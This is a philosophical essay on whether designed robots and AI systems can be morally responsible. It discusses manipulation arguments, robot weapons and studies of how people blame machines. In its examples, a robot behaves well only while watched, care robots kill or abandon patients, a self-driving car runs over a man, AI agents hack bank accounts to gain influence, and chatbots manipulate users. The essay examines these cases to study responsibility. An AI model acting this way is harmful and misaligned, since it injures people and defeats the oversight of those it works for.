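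Hakli and Mäkelä could repair their argument by dropping their appeal to the reward function and saying instead that training gives a robot its aims and that the robot cannot shed them. It would not matter that nobody intended those aims, because on Mele's account a value can be compelled even if no agent was its source.

But the repaired step needs evidence about the particular robot. Persuading a language model often changes it only for that conversation, so a lasting change in its aims would normally take further training, which its developers control. The argument is therefore fairly plausible for most present systems. It would be weaker for a robot that could do what the mercenary did, by examining its own aims, deciding that one was bad, and arranging its own retraining.

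### The same excuse for human beings

One objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. A baby learns what to do partly through pleasure and pain, much as a robot learns through rewards. The baby didn't choose to like sweetness and dislike burns, and it will never completely lose either attitude. If a robot's reward function excuses the robot, pleasure and pain seem to excuse everyone.

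Hakli and Mäkelä reply that whether outside influences destroy autonomy depends on how they determine what someone is like. Genes and upbringing leave a person room to acquire values authentically, while engineering is closer to what the dean did to Beth.

Gudmunsen thinks this is a good reply to people who believe that determinism rules out responsibility for everyone, but not to the many critics who are compatibilists and accept that a fully determined agent can be responsible. These critics want to know why engineering undermines responsibility more than genes and upbringing do, if the resulting agent is equally good at reflecting on its values and responding to reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä say that engineering resembles manipulation, but the critics dispute whether the resemblance matters. One difference is that the dean took away values Beth already had, while a new robot had no earlier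 values to lose.

A value that a person cannot give up does not always excuse what they do. A father may be unable to stop loving his daughter, and he did not choose to be that way. If he bribes an examiner to get her into medical school, we still blame him, because he could have acted on that love by helping her honestly. Similarly, a robot might have many decent ways to pursue its basic aim.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

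Philosophers of free will have long used imaginary cases of manipulated and designed people to test theories of responsibility, and De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, survey the debate. The best known are Derk Pereboom's four cases, in each of which Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill a man called White. Plum responds to reasons and approves of his own motives, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions each time. Only the background changes:

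- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes him reason so selfishly that he decides to kill.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day kill White.
- Plum grew up in a selfish society, which instilled the same tendencies in him.
- Plum had an ordinary life in a deterministic world, came to have the same tendencies, and kills White without anybody having manipulated him.

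Pereboom starts from the judgement that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects Plum's responsibility. For instance, it would be arbitrary to hold Plum responsible merely because the scientists did their work forty years before the killing rather than a few seconds before. Pereboom concludes that neither Plum nor anyone else is responsible in the ordinary deterministic world. A designed robot most resembles the Plum whom scientists programmed at the beginning of his life.

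Mele's zygote argument reaches the same conclusion with a single comparison. Diana is a goddess who knows the state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote in a woman. The zygote grows into Ernie, who thinks carefully, performs the act he judges best, and so brings about the event. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for the act. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. If the origin of the zygote makes no relevant difference, Bernie is not responsible either.

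If these arguments excuse robots, they also excuse every person whose acts are fully determined. Adding some randomness would not clearly make anyone more responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a gentle woman until manipulators replace her values overnight with a killer's. Her past and the laws of nature leave it open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious, and she kills the first. She still doesn't seem responsible. So anyone who wants to blame people but excuse robots because of their origin has to find a relevant difference between design and an ordinary human start in life.

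### Accepting that the designed agent is responsible

Some philosophers accept that Ernie is responsible, a response called a hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt thought that a manipulator could create a morally free agent, and wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Gary Watson held that compatibilists must accept that free agents can be products of design. On this view, a robot whose present make-up met the conditions for responsibility would be as responsible as a person who met them.

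The reply is hard to accept for Beth, and harder still for a Plum whose thoughts change at the press of a button. De Marco and Cyr discuss several ways to make it easier, including the suggestion that our anger at the manipulator distorts our judgement of the victim. On this view, we blame Diana and wrongly conclude that Ernie must be innocent, although two people can be to blame for the same death. But some cases have no manipulator. Natalie, a kind woman, goes to sleep during a strange electromagnetic storm, wakes up with a killer's values and kills her neighbour. If she seems innocent too, anger at a manipulator cannot be the whole explanation.

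Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards, starting with the Plum who had an ordinary life in a deterministic world. An open-minded person would not yet know whether that Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should be equally undecided about the Plum whose neuroscientists pressed a button. Defenders of this strategy point out that new parents and religious converts report radical changes in themselves that they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet we do not usually excuse what they do afterwards.

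McKenna also suggests that people whose values others have replaced are just as responsible for their later acts as people who shaped their own values, but are responsible for fewer things. Mele's character Chuck shaped his own. As a boy, he enjoyed torturing animals but had mixed feelings about it, so he deliberately worked on himself until he enjoyed it wholeheartedly. He later killed a homeless man. Chuck is to blame for the killing and also for becoming someone who would enjoy it. A robot that let a patient die might be to blame for the death but not for its own callousness. This seems more sensible than treating design as a complete excuse.

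### Looking for a difference between design and growing up

Soft-line replies accept that the manipulated person is not responsible but deny that the same is true of ordinary people. John Martin Fischer gives this reply when scientists manipulate Plum by pressing a button, but not when they programmed him at birth. The button interferes with a way of making decisions that Plum already has, whereas programming at birth supplies the one he will grow up with, which can still be his own. Fischer's *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) keeps the historical view of responsibility but argues that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

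If Fischer is right, a robot's design in the factory would not excuse it, but hacking might. Suppose an intruder overwrites the values of a care robot that has worked well for years, and the robot smothers a patient the next night. The robot would be in the position of Mele's Sweet Sally, who is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists give her Chuck's values while she sleeps. This excuse applies only if the robot could already answer for itself before the change. Developers train language models in stages, and later stages suppress habits the model picked up earlier, but this overrides the model's judgement only if it already had judgement of its own.

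Other philosophers think another agent's involvement makes the difference. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes Herdova's argument that Ernie is Diana's tool, while ordinary people are nobody's tools. One sign that someone is a tool is that another agent covertly ensures, without their consent, that they act in a certain way. Another is that the agent has a stake in their doing so. The more of these signs are present, the less responsible the person may be. A robot that a company builds and sells to do a job shows at least some of them, although makers of learning systems often cannot ensure what those systems will do.

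In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen proposed that an agent cannot be responsible for an act whose causal source is another agent's action. He takes the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define it as the cause most strongly and reliably connected with the result. If you go home, the source is normally your decision, since you would have stayed out if you had decided to. But if a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper. Gudmunsen thinks designers are usually in the kidnapper's position. If the circumstances had been different, they would have changed the design to get the same result, as someone making golf balls for the moon would choose a heavier material. Parents who decide to have a child have no such control over what the child later does.

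Gudmunsen concluded that no existing artificial system could be responsible, but his criterion may not support so broad a conclusion. The developers of a language model make choices that affect everything it does, but they could seldom have redesigned it to give one particular answer to one particular stranger. The stranger's question and the model's own processing may explain that answer better than the developers' choices do. The proposal also implies that what the psychologists did excuses Sally but the storm does not excuse Natalie, because a storm is not an agent. Gudmunsen accepts this implication for a similar case. But neither woman had any control over what happened to her in the night, so it is hard to see why only one of them should have an excuse.

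### What designers would have to do

Gudmunsen's later paper, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), is more optimistic and argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Each reply to cases like Ernie's allows designed agents to be responsible, but some replies constrain designers far more than others do.

Frankfurt's and Watson's replies are the least demanding. Designers could use any method, provided they built a mind of the right kind, for example one whose actions fit the values it endorses on reflection. Building such a mind may be extremely difficult, but the robot's origin would not be a further obstacle to its being morally responsible.

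Fischer's reply would also require the robot's way of making decisions to be its own. Once developers had built a responsible robot, they could give it reasons to behave differently, but if they overwrote its values, it might no longer be responsible for what it did next.

A theory based on causal sources is much harder to satisfy, because the designers would have to keep their own choices from being the main explanation of what the robot does. In the thesis, Gudmunsen considers choosing a robot's desires at random. If designers draw them from a list, they still wrote the list. If they generate the desires themselves at random, they probably won't get a coherent agent. He prefers to let artificial organisms evolve, because natural selection is not an agent and also shaped human motives.

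Under this last theory, manufacturers would benefit from carelessness. If a manufacturer worked hard to make its robots kind, the robots would deserve no credit for their kindness, but if it let their values evolve unsupervised, they might become cruel and deserve blame for it. The careless manufacturer would still bear its own responsibility, but it could also blame its robots.

### A duplicate with an invented past

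Dennett thought that moral standing depends on what an agent is like now. He considered how engineers might produce a machine like HAL, the computer in *2001*. In practice it would need years of learning, preferably in a body among people. But once one machine had learned, engineers could copy it, and in principle they could write the same information by hand, including memories of a childhood that never took place. The resulting machine would have exactly the abilities, dispositions, strengths and weaknesses of someone who had lived that life. So, Dennett argued, it should have whatever moral standing that person would deserve.

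This conflicts with Mele's view of Beth, who has become much like Ann without having lived Ann's life. Dennett's excuse for victims of brainwashing does not cover Beth, because she can still consider new evidence and arguments as well as Ann can.

Moral standing is different from guilt for a particular act. If engineers copied a woman who had poisoned her husband, the duplicate would remember doing it and might even feel remorse, but only the woman would deserve blame for his death, because the duplicate has never poisoned anyone. Guilt for an act therefore depends on history, and Dennett's argument gives no reason to deny this.

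The main disagreement is about how to judge what the duplicate does next. Suppose it and the woman each poison a neighbour for money, after exactly the same deliberation. Each could give the same explanation and would have been receptive to the same objections, which favours treating them alike. A defender of the historical view could reply that the woman had forty years in which to become a different person, and the duplicate had none. That is a reason to be more lenient towards the duplicate on its first day, but it weakens with time, because after ten years of ordinary opportunities to reconsider its values, the duplicate would have a real history too. Robots that keep no memories from one task to the next may never acquire such a history.

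### Built to kill

A robot's origin can also be used to condemn it, but calling an unused robot weapon a murderer at heart assumes that its makers' purpose has become its own.

In Gudmunsen's account, designers give an object its function by intentionally making or changing some material. An object can have a function without having intentions, as a bridge does when it is built to carry traffic. The original function also doesn't determine what the object will do. Designers sometimes build bridges that cannot carry the intended weight, and people find new uses for things. Gudmunsen's example is the drug Ozempic, which doctors first used for diabetes and now often use for obesity. Similarly, an army could rebuild its killing robot to clear mines, though the robot would still have been made to kill.

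Ernie does not share Diana's intention just because she has complete control over his future. Suppose she designed him to open a sluice gate because she wants a man downstream to die. Ernie has never heard of Diana and does not know that anyone is downstream. He opens the gate to save a village from flooding, so he does not intend the man's death, even though Diana designed him to cause it.

A robot that learns might adopt its makers' aim, but experiments on misgeneralised goals show that developers cannot assume it will. If developers rewarded a weapon for hitting enemy vehicles, it might learn to steer towards anything hot. Its training history would be only one clue to its goal, so they would also have to study its behaviour and internal workings.

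A robot's makers may also have an innocent purpose and still produce a robot that acts with apparent indifference to human life. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) compares two taxi drivers whose main goal is profit: Travis, a human, and Tesber, a self-driving car. Each finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane, works out that driving over him is the quickest way on and that nobody will notice, and drives over him. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if Travis's indifference makes him blameworthy, so does Tesber's. They mean blameworthy only in the sense of attributability, so Tesber might not deserve punishment. They explain a lack of good will as a lack of desires for what is right or good for its own sake.

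If Tesber is to blame, it is for what it did and what it failed to care about, though critics may doubt that a car can lack good will in the way that a man can. Likewise, we can condemn Travis without asking where he got his love of money. Tesber's makers presumably wanted a profitable taxi, so if we judged it by their purpose alone, it would look far more innocent than the weapon in the warehouse, even though the weapon has hurt nobody.

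The theories that make origin important also fail to support condemning a robot because it was built to kill. On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, values that engineers install are not authentically the robot's own, so having been made to kill would count in its favour. Herdova's view has a similar result, because a weapon is an especially clear case of a tool. On Frankfurt's view, the makers' purpose is irrelevant. A robot could become more blameworthy by learning what it was built for, reflecting on it and approving, like a young man who knowingly joins his family's protection racket. But we would then be blaming it for approving of killing, which a robot built to sort parcels could also come to do.

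A robot's purpose reflects on the people who gave it that purpose. *Instrumental Robots* argues that it is reckless to send an armed robot against enemy fighters knowing that nobody can predict how it will carry out the task, and that its designers or users would clearly be responsible for a bad outcome. Some of the horror people feel at "killer robots" may be a reasonable judgement of those who order and build them, misdirected at the robots.

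### The childhood of Robert Harris

Watson discussed a real killer, Robert Harris, in his essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). In 1978, Harris stole a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego to use in a bank robbery. He shot them both dead, then ate what was left of their hamburgers. Even other prisoners on death row detested him. But his childhood had been terrible. His father beat him, and his mother blamed and rejected him. At fourteen he went to a youth detention centre, where other inmates raped him. One of his sisters remembered him as a sensitive little boy who had badly wanted his mother's affection.

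These facts help explain how Harris became so cruel, but Watson did not think they simply excuse him. They do not show that he misunderstood what he was doing or that the cruelty was not really his. They leave readers with sympathy for the boy and outrage at the man, and neither feeling removes the other. Watson also noticed the more personal worry that, if Harris's cruelty is an understandable response to what people did to him, others might have become just as cruel in his place. This is a problem of moral luck, in which the blame someone deserves seems to depend on things outside their control.

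The worry about luck also applies to robots, since no robot chooses its makers. But there is less reason to sympathize with a robot built as a weapon than with Harris. His parents hurt a child who could suffer and who might have grown up differently, whereas engineers who build a weapon from scratch have not ruined an earlier, gentler robot. The care robot that an intruder reprogrammed would be more like Harris, at least if it could feel, because it would then be a victim as well as a culprit.

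Harris's history also does not support the idea that a robot's origin could make it guilty. People are outraged at him because he shot two boys. Someone who knew only about his first fourteen years might have feared what he would become, but would have had no reason to call him a murderer.

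## How people judge the character of humans and robots

Robert Harris finished his victims' hamburgers after killing them. This did them no further harm, but many people who hear the story may find it one of the worst details. *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, 2015) explains such reactions by arguing that people often care less about whether an act was wrong than about whether the person who did it is good or bad. Traits such as honesty or empathy may outlast any single act, so knowing about them helps people decide whom to trust. If people read acts as signs of character, a minor act that reveals a lot can count for more than a harmful one that reveals little.

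### Small acts that reveal a lot

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, compared how people judge an act with how they judge the person who did it. They used a story about a man who learns that his girlfriend has been unfaithful and, in a rage, beats up either her or her cat. Each of 273 adults read one version and rated either the act or the man's character from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse. Participants rated beating the woman as the worse act, with an average of 79.98 against 73.03 for beating the cat. But they rated the character of the man who beat the cat as worse, with an average of 61.42 against 51.03 for the man who beat the woman.

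Rarity alone does not appear to explain why beating a cat seems more revealing. In a companion study, 68 students compared the two men directly and thought attacks on cats were less common, but their ratings of rarity did not predict their verdicts on the men. The larger study's questions about character are a more serious limitation, because they asked how sadistic and cruel the man was and whether he had normal human feelings. The results therefore show that people found the cat-beater colder, but people might still have thought the other man worse overall.

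According to Uhlmann and colleagues, people also think an act reveals more about character if it has few plausible explanations, if the agent decided on it quickly, or if the agent sacrificed something to do it. Bad acts usually reveal more than good ones, because people often have selfish reasons for being generous. In one study, participants thought that a manager who mistreated only his black employees revealed more about himself than one who mistreated everybody, although the first manager harmed far fewer people. In another, participants choosing a chief executive would rather pay one candidate an extra $1 million in salary than hire another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table.

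An act that people approve of can still count against someone's character. Participants praised a hospital administrator who bought equipment that would save many lives instead of paying for one boy's operation, but they also thought he lacked empathy.

Some of these clues are much less useful for judging robots. A nurse who decides in a second to let a patient die seems callous because most people would agonise over it. A robot may make all its decisions in a fraction of a second, so we can't judge from its speed how much it cares. A robot that spends an hour helping someone may also have had nothing else it wanted to do, in which case it sacrificed nothing by helping.

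People may also be less suspicious of a robot's good deeds. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) predicts that people will suspect fewer ulterior motives in an AI that makes sure others follow moral rules than in a human who does the same job. People would then have one less reason to discount an AI's good behaviour, but they would also be easier to fool if it behaved well only because it was being watched.

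### When the verdict on character comes first

A judgement of character can also change how people see the facts. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke about a driver who has a complicated accident while speeding home. Participants were more likely to see the driver as the cause if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than if he wanted to hide a present for someone he loved. Participants in a different study considered an airline passenger whom hijackers forced to kill another hostage. They held the passenger more responsible if he had wanted to kill the man anyway.

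Alicke regards the effect of the cocaine as an irrational bias. Uhlmann and colleagues reply that it may be reasonable for people who are trying to find out whom they can trust, especially if they don't know exactly what happened. This is a good reason to refuse to lend the driver a car, but a much weaker reason to conclude that he caused the accident, because a speeding car is just as hard to stop whether the driver is hiding cocaine or a present.

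Uhlmann and colleagues say that moral psychology aims to explain how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to make them. An experiment can show that the cocaine affects blame, but to decide whether it should, we need an argument about what makes someone responsible for a crash. Similarly, an experiment might show that people blame a robot more when it looks menacing, but the robot might still deserve no blame at all.

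### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Sparrow thought that people typically baulk at holding a machine morally responsible. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with 513 American participants. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis knows about the pollution in half the versions. The season is then either dry, and many people become seriously ill, or so rainy that nobody does.

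Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also said how far they agreed that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, and that Jarvis wanted to pollute it. Stuart and Kneer used the question about knowledge to measure recklessness, which here means knowingly running a risk of harm.

Participants thought the action about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot did it. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less, except when it did not know and nobody fell ill. What the agent knew accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for only about 4%.

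The three agents also received similar ratings for recklessness. On average, participants agreed that Jarvis was reckless when the story said that Jarvis knew, and disagreed when it said that Jarvis did not know. They generally doubted that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, whichever kind of agent Jarvis was.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people say a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech, much as they say that a car doesn't want to start. They let participants choose more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the human. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because participants had already read explicitly that the robot knew. The result doesn't show that they would have credited a real robot with knowledge after watching it spread fertiliser.

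Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it did not. When Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants were also less inclined to agree that the robot knew than that the human did.

Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people want to find a human they can hold responsible, so they play down the robot's guilt. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Stuart and Kneer did not ask participants how much blame the farming company or the robot's makers deserved. Whatever the explanation, the pattern is hard to justify as a judgement of what the robot deserves. Philosophers disagree about whether a bad outcome should increase blame, but it is difficult to see why a dry summer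 should make the robot's decision more excusable.

Their review of earlier work cites Van der Woerdt and Haselager, who found that people blamed a robot more when it failed through an apparent lack of effort than through a lack of ability. So people can distinguish what a robot is able to do from what it tries to do, and they do not treat ability alone as a fault.

### How much mind people see in a cruel robot

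In films, a robot that turns on its makers often seems to have acquired a mind of its own. Moral typecasting, a psychological theory, similarly predicts that people will see more of a mind in a robot that does harm. According to the theory, people see a moral event as something one being does to another, and they credit the doer with the abilities needed to act, such as planning and self-control, whether the deed is good or bad. Research on dehumanisation suggests that people would see less of a mind in such a robot, because they tend to deny human qualities to those who do terrible things.

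In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) compared these predictions in three experiments about a robot and an elderly man who falls. They measured three aspects of mind: agency (abilities such as planning and communicating), experience (feelings such as fear and pleasure) and consciousness.

In the first experiment, 125 people read about a care robot that either attacked the man or failed to support him. They saw the attacking robot as having less agency and consciousness than the other robot, but about as much experience. But they rated even the attack only 2.86 out of 7 for intentionality, so the experiment was a poor test of how people see deliberate harm.

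In the second experiment, 112 people saw pictures. A robot reaching out to help scored higher for experience than one attacking with a club (3.39 versus 2.67 out of 7), but the differences in agency and consciousness were not significant.

The third experiment is the most convincing, because its 129 participants watched animations and clearly regarded the attack as deliberate. In the animations, a human or a robot either kicked an old man in the back or ran to help him. Participants scored the attacker lower than the helper on all three measures, whether the attacker was a human or a robot. So the evidence mostly suggests that people see less mind in a robot that harms deliberately than in one that helps.

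The meaning of "less mind" is less clear. The questions about agency included whether the robot understood other people and could tell right from wrong. A viewer who had watched it kick an old man might rate it low on both while thinking it fully able to plan. Some of the effect may therefore come from viewers judging the attacker to be morally deficient.

If participants really did see less mind in the attacker, their verdicts partly conflict. They judged the kick to be very wrong and intentional, but a being with less understanding and self-control would normally have a better excuse. People seem to treat human killers the same way, and may call them animals or monsters while demanding the harshest punishment. Neither the insults nor the demand for punishment is good evidence of how much the killer understood.

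### Judges and a biological explanation

A scientific explanation of someone's character can affect judgements of blame and danger in opposite directions. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019) explains that legal theorists call evidence of a brain disorder a double-edged sword because the disorder may make a defendant seem both less responsible for his crime and more likely to commit another.

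*The double-edged sword* (Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery, 2012) tested how evidence of a biological cause of psychopathy affected sentencing by 181 US state trial judges. The judges read a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a man diagnosed with psychopathy who was awaiting sentence for a violent crime. Some of them also read expert testimony about a biological cause of his psychopathy. These judges gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, about 8% shorter than the average of 13.93 years among the other judges.

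Judges gave reasons for both lighter and heavier sentences. The biological explanation raised the proportion who listed mitigating factors from 29.7% to 47.8%, but 86.7% of judges listed aggravating ones. According to Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*, judges tended to see psychopathic offenders as dangerous whether or not they had read the scientific evidence. Stanford Law School's *How Genetic Explanations for Violent Behavior Influence Criminal Sentencing* adds that judges seem inclined to give much longer sentences to people with this diagnosis. The explanation may therefore have removed only part of the extra time that the diagnosis had added. One judge quoted in The Psychologist wrote that "these factors balance out".

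The length of a prison sentence cannot show how much a judge blames a defendant, because it also depends on how dangerous the judge thinks the defendant is. A judge persuaded by testimony that a defendant is less guilty but more dangerous might choose the same sentence as a judge who was not persuaded by it.

A biological cause alone probably does not justify leniency either. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that addiction and antisocial personality disorder also have biological bases, and that half of prisoners are diagnosed with the personality disorder, then asked why these conditions should not shorten sentences too. If a cause in the brain were enough for an excuse, nearly everyone would have one. A defence lawyer would do better to argue that the condition damaged a particular ability, such as the ability to respond to moral reasons.

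A robot's dispositions also always have some mechanical explanation, even if engineers have not found it yet. But this explanation may not make people more lenient towards the robot. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Shank and DeSanti in which telling people about an AI system's algorithm led them to attribute more of a mind to the system and to blame it more. Perhaps a description of its algorithm makes a machine sound clever, unlike a description of a brain disorder, which makes a person sound damaged.

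### Blame for chatbots and AI agents

Researchers have recently studied how people divide blame between an AI and the humans around it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an experiment with a story about an AI agent that takes money by hacking into bank accounts. The story is now plausible, since AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026. Between 52 and 56 people read each of the story's three versions and rated blame from 0 to 100.

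| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI decides to seek money, and to hack to get it | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime itself. Whether it also chose the goal made almost no difference, even though the AI that chose its own goal wanted the money to gain influence over society. On the person-centred account, wanting power should reveal a worse character than carrying out an instruction in a bad way. Perhaps participants thought the hacking already revealed enough about the AI's character, or perhaps they took an AI's motives less seriously than a person's.

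In an earlier study of the second version, Carro and Lagnado asked 50 people to explain their ratings. Intent and foresight made up 26% of the explanations, and the AI's capability only 6%. When the two agents swapped roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal role participants gave the user, but not the AI.

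Working with an AI may increase the blame a human receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's morally bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

People also disagree about who is responsible when a chatbot manipulates users. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants chatbot replies that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and biased framing. Some held the company or its developers responsible, others named the model or the user, and many described the responsibility as shared or unclear.

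The form of a question can affect where people place blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. In one case, a couple fell for a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors learned some of the legal tests for fault, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the firm that deployed the AI, and the AI system. About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI.

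Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person, so they had to divide the fault again without it. Jurors who had blamed the AI often moved some of its share to the user or the victim. They did so in 27% to 73% of their answers, depending on the calculation, although the victims had done nothing more. Some shares had to rise because the total still had to be 100%, but a real court could use such a figure to reduce a victim's compensation.

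Surveys like these can correct philosophers' mistakes about what people find natural. They show that many people will blame a machine, partly because of what they think it knew and chose. Most philosophers would agree that knowledge and choice matter, so people do not seem to be blaming machines at random. But they may still be wrong about whether a particular machine knew or chose anything. Even if all 199 jurors had blamed the AI for the fake kidnapping, we would still have to examine the AI to learn whether it understood that it was helping to deceive anyone.

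## Whether a disposition to harm is itself blameworthy

Suppose engineers studied the care robot that stayed silent in simulated trials, and became certain that it would let a real patient die rather than disobey an instruction not to disturb the staff. It has never worked on a ward, so nobody has died. If it is already blameworthy, then a being can deserve blame for what it would do as well as for what it has done. Few people say this about human beings, but the philosopher Michael Zimmerman does. He derives it from a principle about control that many people find obvious.

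A disposition to harm can be blameworthy only in a robot with the capacities that blame requires. A robot without them could not be to blame for a patient's death, so it could not be to blame for being disposed to cause one.

### Dispositions, wishes, intentions and plans

A disposition is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, and it can hold even if those conditions never arise. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if it fell onto a stone floor. Similarly, the care robot may be disposed to stay silent while a patient dies, yet spend its whole working life on a ward where nobody gives it the instruction that would lead it to do so.

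Circumstances can hide a disposition. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive a fall. Similarly, a robot that behaved well only while people were watching might still be disposed to harm them.

A wish to harm differs from a disposition to harm because it may have no connection with what someone would do. A daughter worn out by nursing her father may wish he would die and yet be incapable of hurting him. If she intends to kill him, she has decided to do it, and if she makes a plan, she has also worked out how. Once she puts poison in his tea, she may be guilty of attempted murder even if he never drinks it. A disposition to harm requires no wish, intention, plan or attempt. A man who would trample strangers to escape a burning theatre has probably never wished to hurt anyone, and he may sincerely believe that he would let others go first.

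Some dispositions include a decision. One judge may have resolved to accept the next bribe he is offered, while another has never thought about bribes but would accept one if offered. Both are disposed to take a bribe, but only the first has already decided to. Examples in this debate often leave it unclear whether the disposition includes a decision, although it is much easier to blame someone who has decided to do wrong.

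A disposition to harm may also reveal nothing about what a being cares about. If a wiring fault switched off the care robot's microphone whenever the robot received the instruction, the robot would be just as dangerous to patients, but its silence would not express disregard for them.

### Blaming people for what they are like

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that an act is over almost as soon as it happens, so it can count against someone only if it comes from something lasting in him. He thought this explained why we blame people less for what they do in haste than for what they do after deliberation. He also observed that we still admire a good man in a dungeon, where his goodness can no longer help anybody. By the same reasoning, we should condemn a cruel man in a dungeon if we can learn that he is cruel without seeing him harm anyone.

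The people who thought worse of a man for beating a cat than for beating a woman seem to have judged him as Hume would. But Hume's view explains judgements of character better than it explains guilt. A gentle man who kills once, in a rage that never returns, has shown little lasting cruelty, but he is still guilty of the killing. Someone who would kill but never has may have a terrible character without being guilty of anything.

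Robert Adams argued in *Involuntary Sins* (1985) that people can be blamed for their states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) reports his observation that we blame people for racist attitudes even if we don't think they control them. On his account, someone is directly responsible for an attitude such as anger or contempt if he is responding to information rich enough for him to appreciate fairly well what the attitude is about and why it matters morally. His critics reply that we ought to blame a racist only for what he does, including his failure to work on his attitudes. They may also say that we can judge him vicious without holding him accountable.

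Even if Adams is right, his argument applies only to attitudes a person already has. A man who despises his neighbours has a bad attitude however politely he treats them, but a man who feels no contempt now and would come to despise them if a demagogue took power has no bad attitude yet for anyone to blame. Adams's argument might therefore justify blaming a care robot that already held its patients in contempt, but not one that would come to do so only after some misfortune.

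George Sher also defended blame for traits, in *In Praise of Blame* (2006). For Sher, blaming someone means believing that he has acted badly or has a bad character, and wanting this not to be so. Anger and reproach usually follow. A man's cruelty affects what he notices, how he thinks and what he chooses, so we can hardly condemn the cruelty without condemning him, even if he could not help becoming cruel. *The Problem of Moral Luck* gives the example of Lucy, whose indifference to strangers' suffering comes largely from the community that formed her. Sher's account allows us to blame Lucy before she has refused to help anyone. But we could blame her in this sense, believing that she is cold and wishing she were not, while thinking it unfair to punish her. Blame of this kind is close to what Watson called attributability, and much weaker than a verdict of guilt.

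### Four kinds of luck

Zimmerman's argument relies on control rather than character. Under the control principle, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on what they control. This is why a visitor is not to blame if a running child shoves them into a Ming vase. A corollary is that we ought not to judge two people differently if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

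Everyday blame often seems to violate both principles. If it is right to blame people in these cases, there is moral luck. Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck in an essay of 1979:

- Resultant luck concerns how an act turns out. Two people each shoot at an enemy, and one enemy trips just as the bullet reaches him.
- Circumstantial luck concerns the situations people face. A German collaborates with the Nazis, while another who would have done the same leads a harmless life because his firm sent him to Argentina in 1929.
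- Constitutive luck concerns what people are like, such as whether their genes and upbringing made them cowardly or selfish.
- Causal luck concerns how earlier events determine what people do. Some philosophers think the circumstantial and constitutive kinds already cover it.

The unused weapon in the warehouse has had circumstantial luck, because no army has sent it to war. Any values its makers gave it are a matter of constitutive luck.

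Resultant luck is the easiest kind to reconcile with the control principle. *moral luck vice and culpability* (2009) compares a drunk driver who narrowly escapes an accident with his exact duplicate, who kills a pedestrian. The lucky driver is just as bad a person, but we can blame him for less. Zimmerman similarly separates the scope of someone's responsibility (what he is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy he is). On his view, the driver who killed someone is responsible for more but is no more blameworthy. This distinction is harder to apply to someone who has done nothing wrong, since both drivers at least drove drunk.

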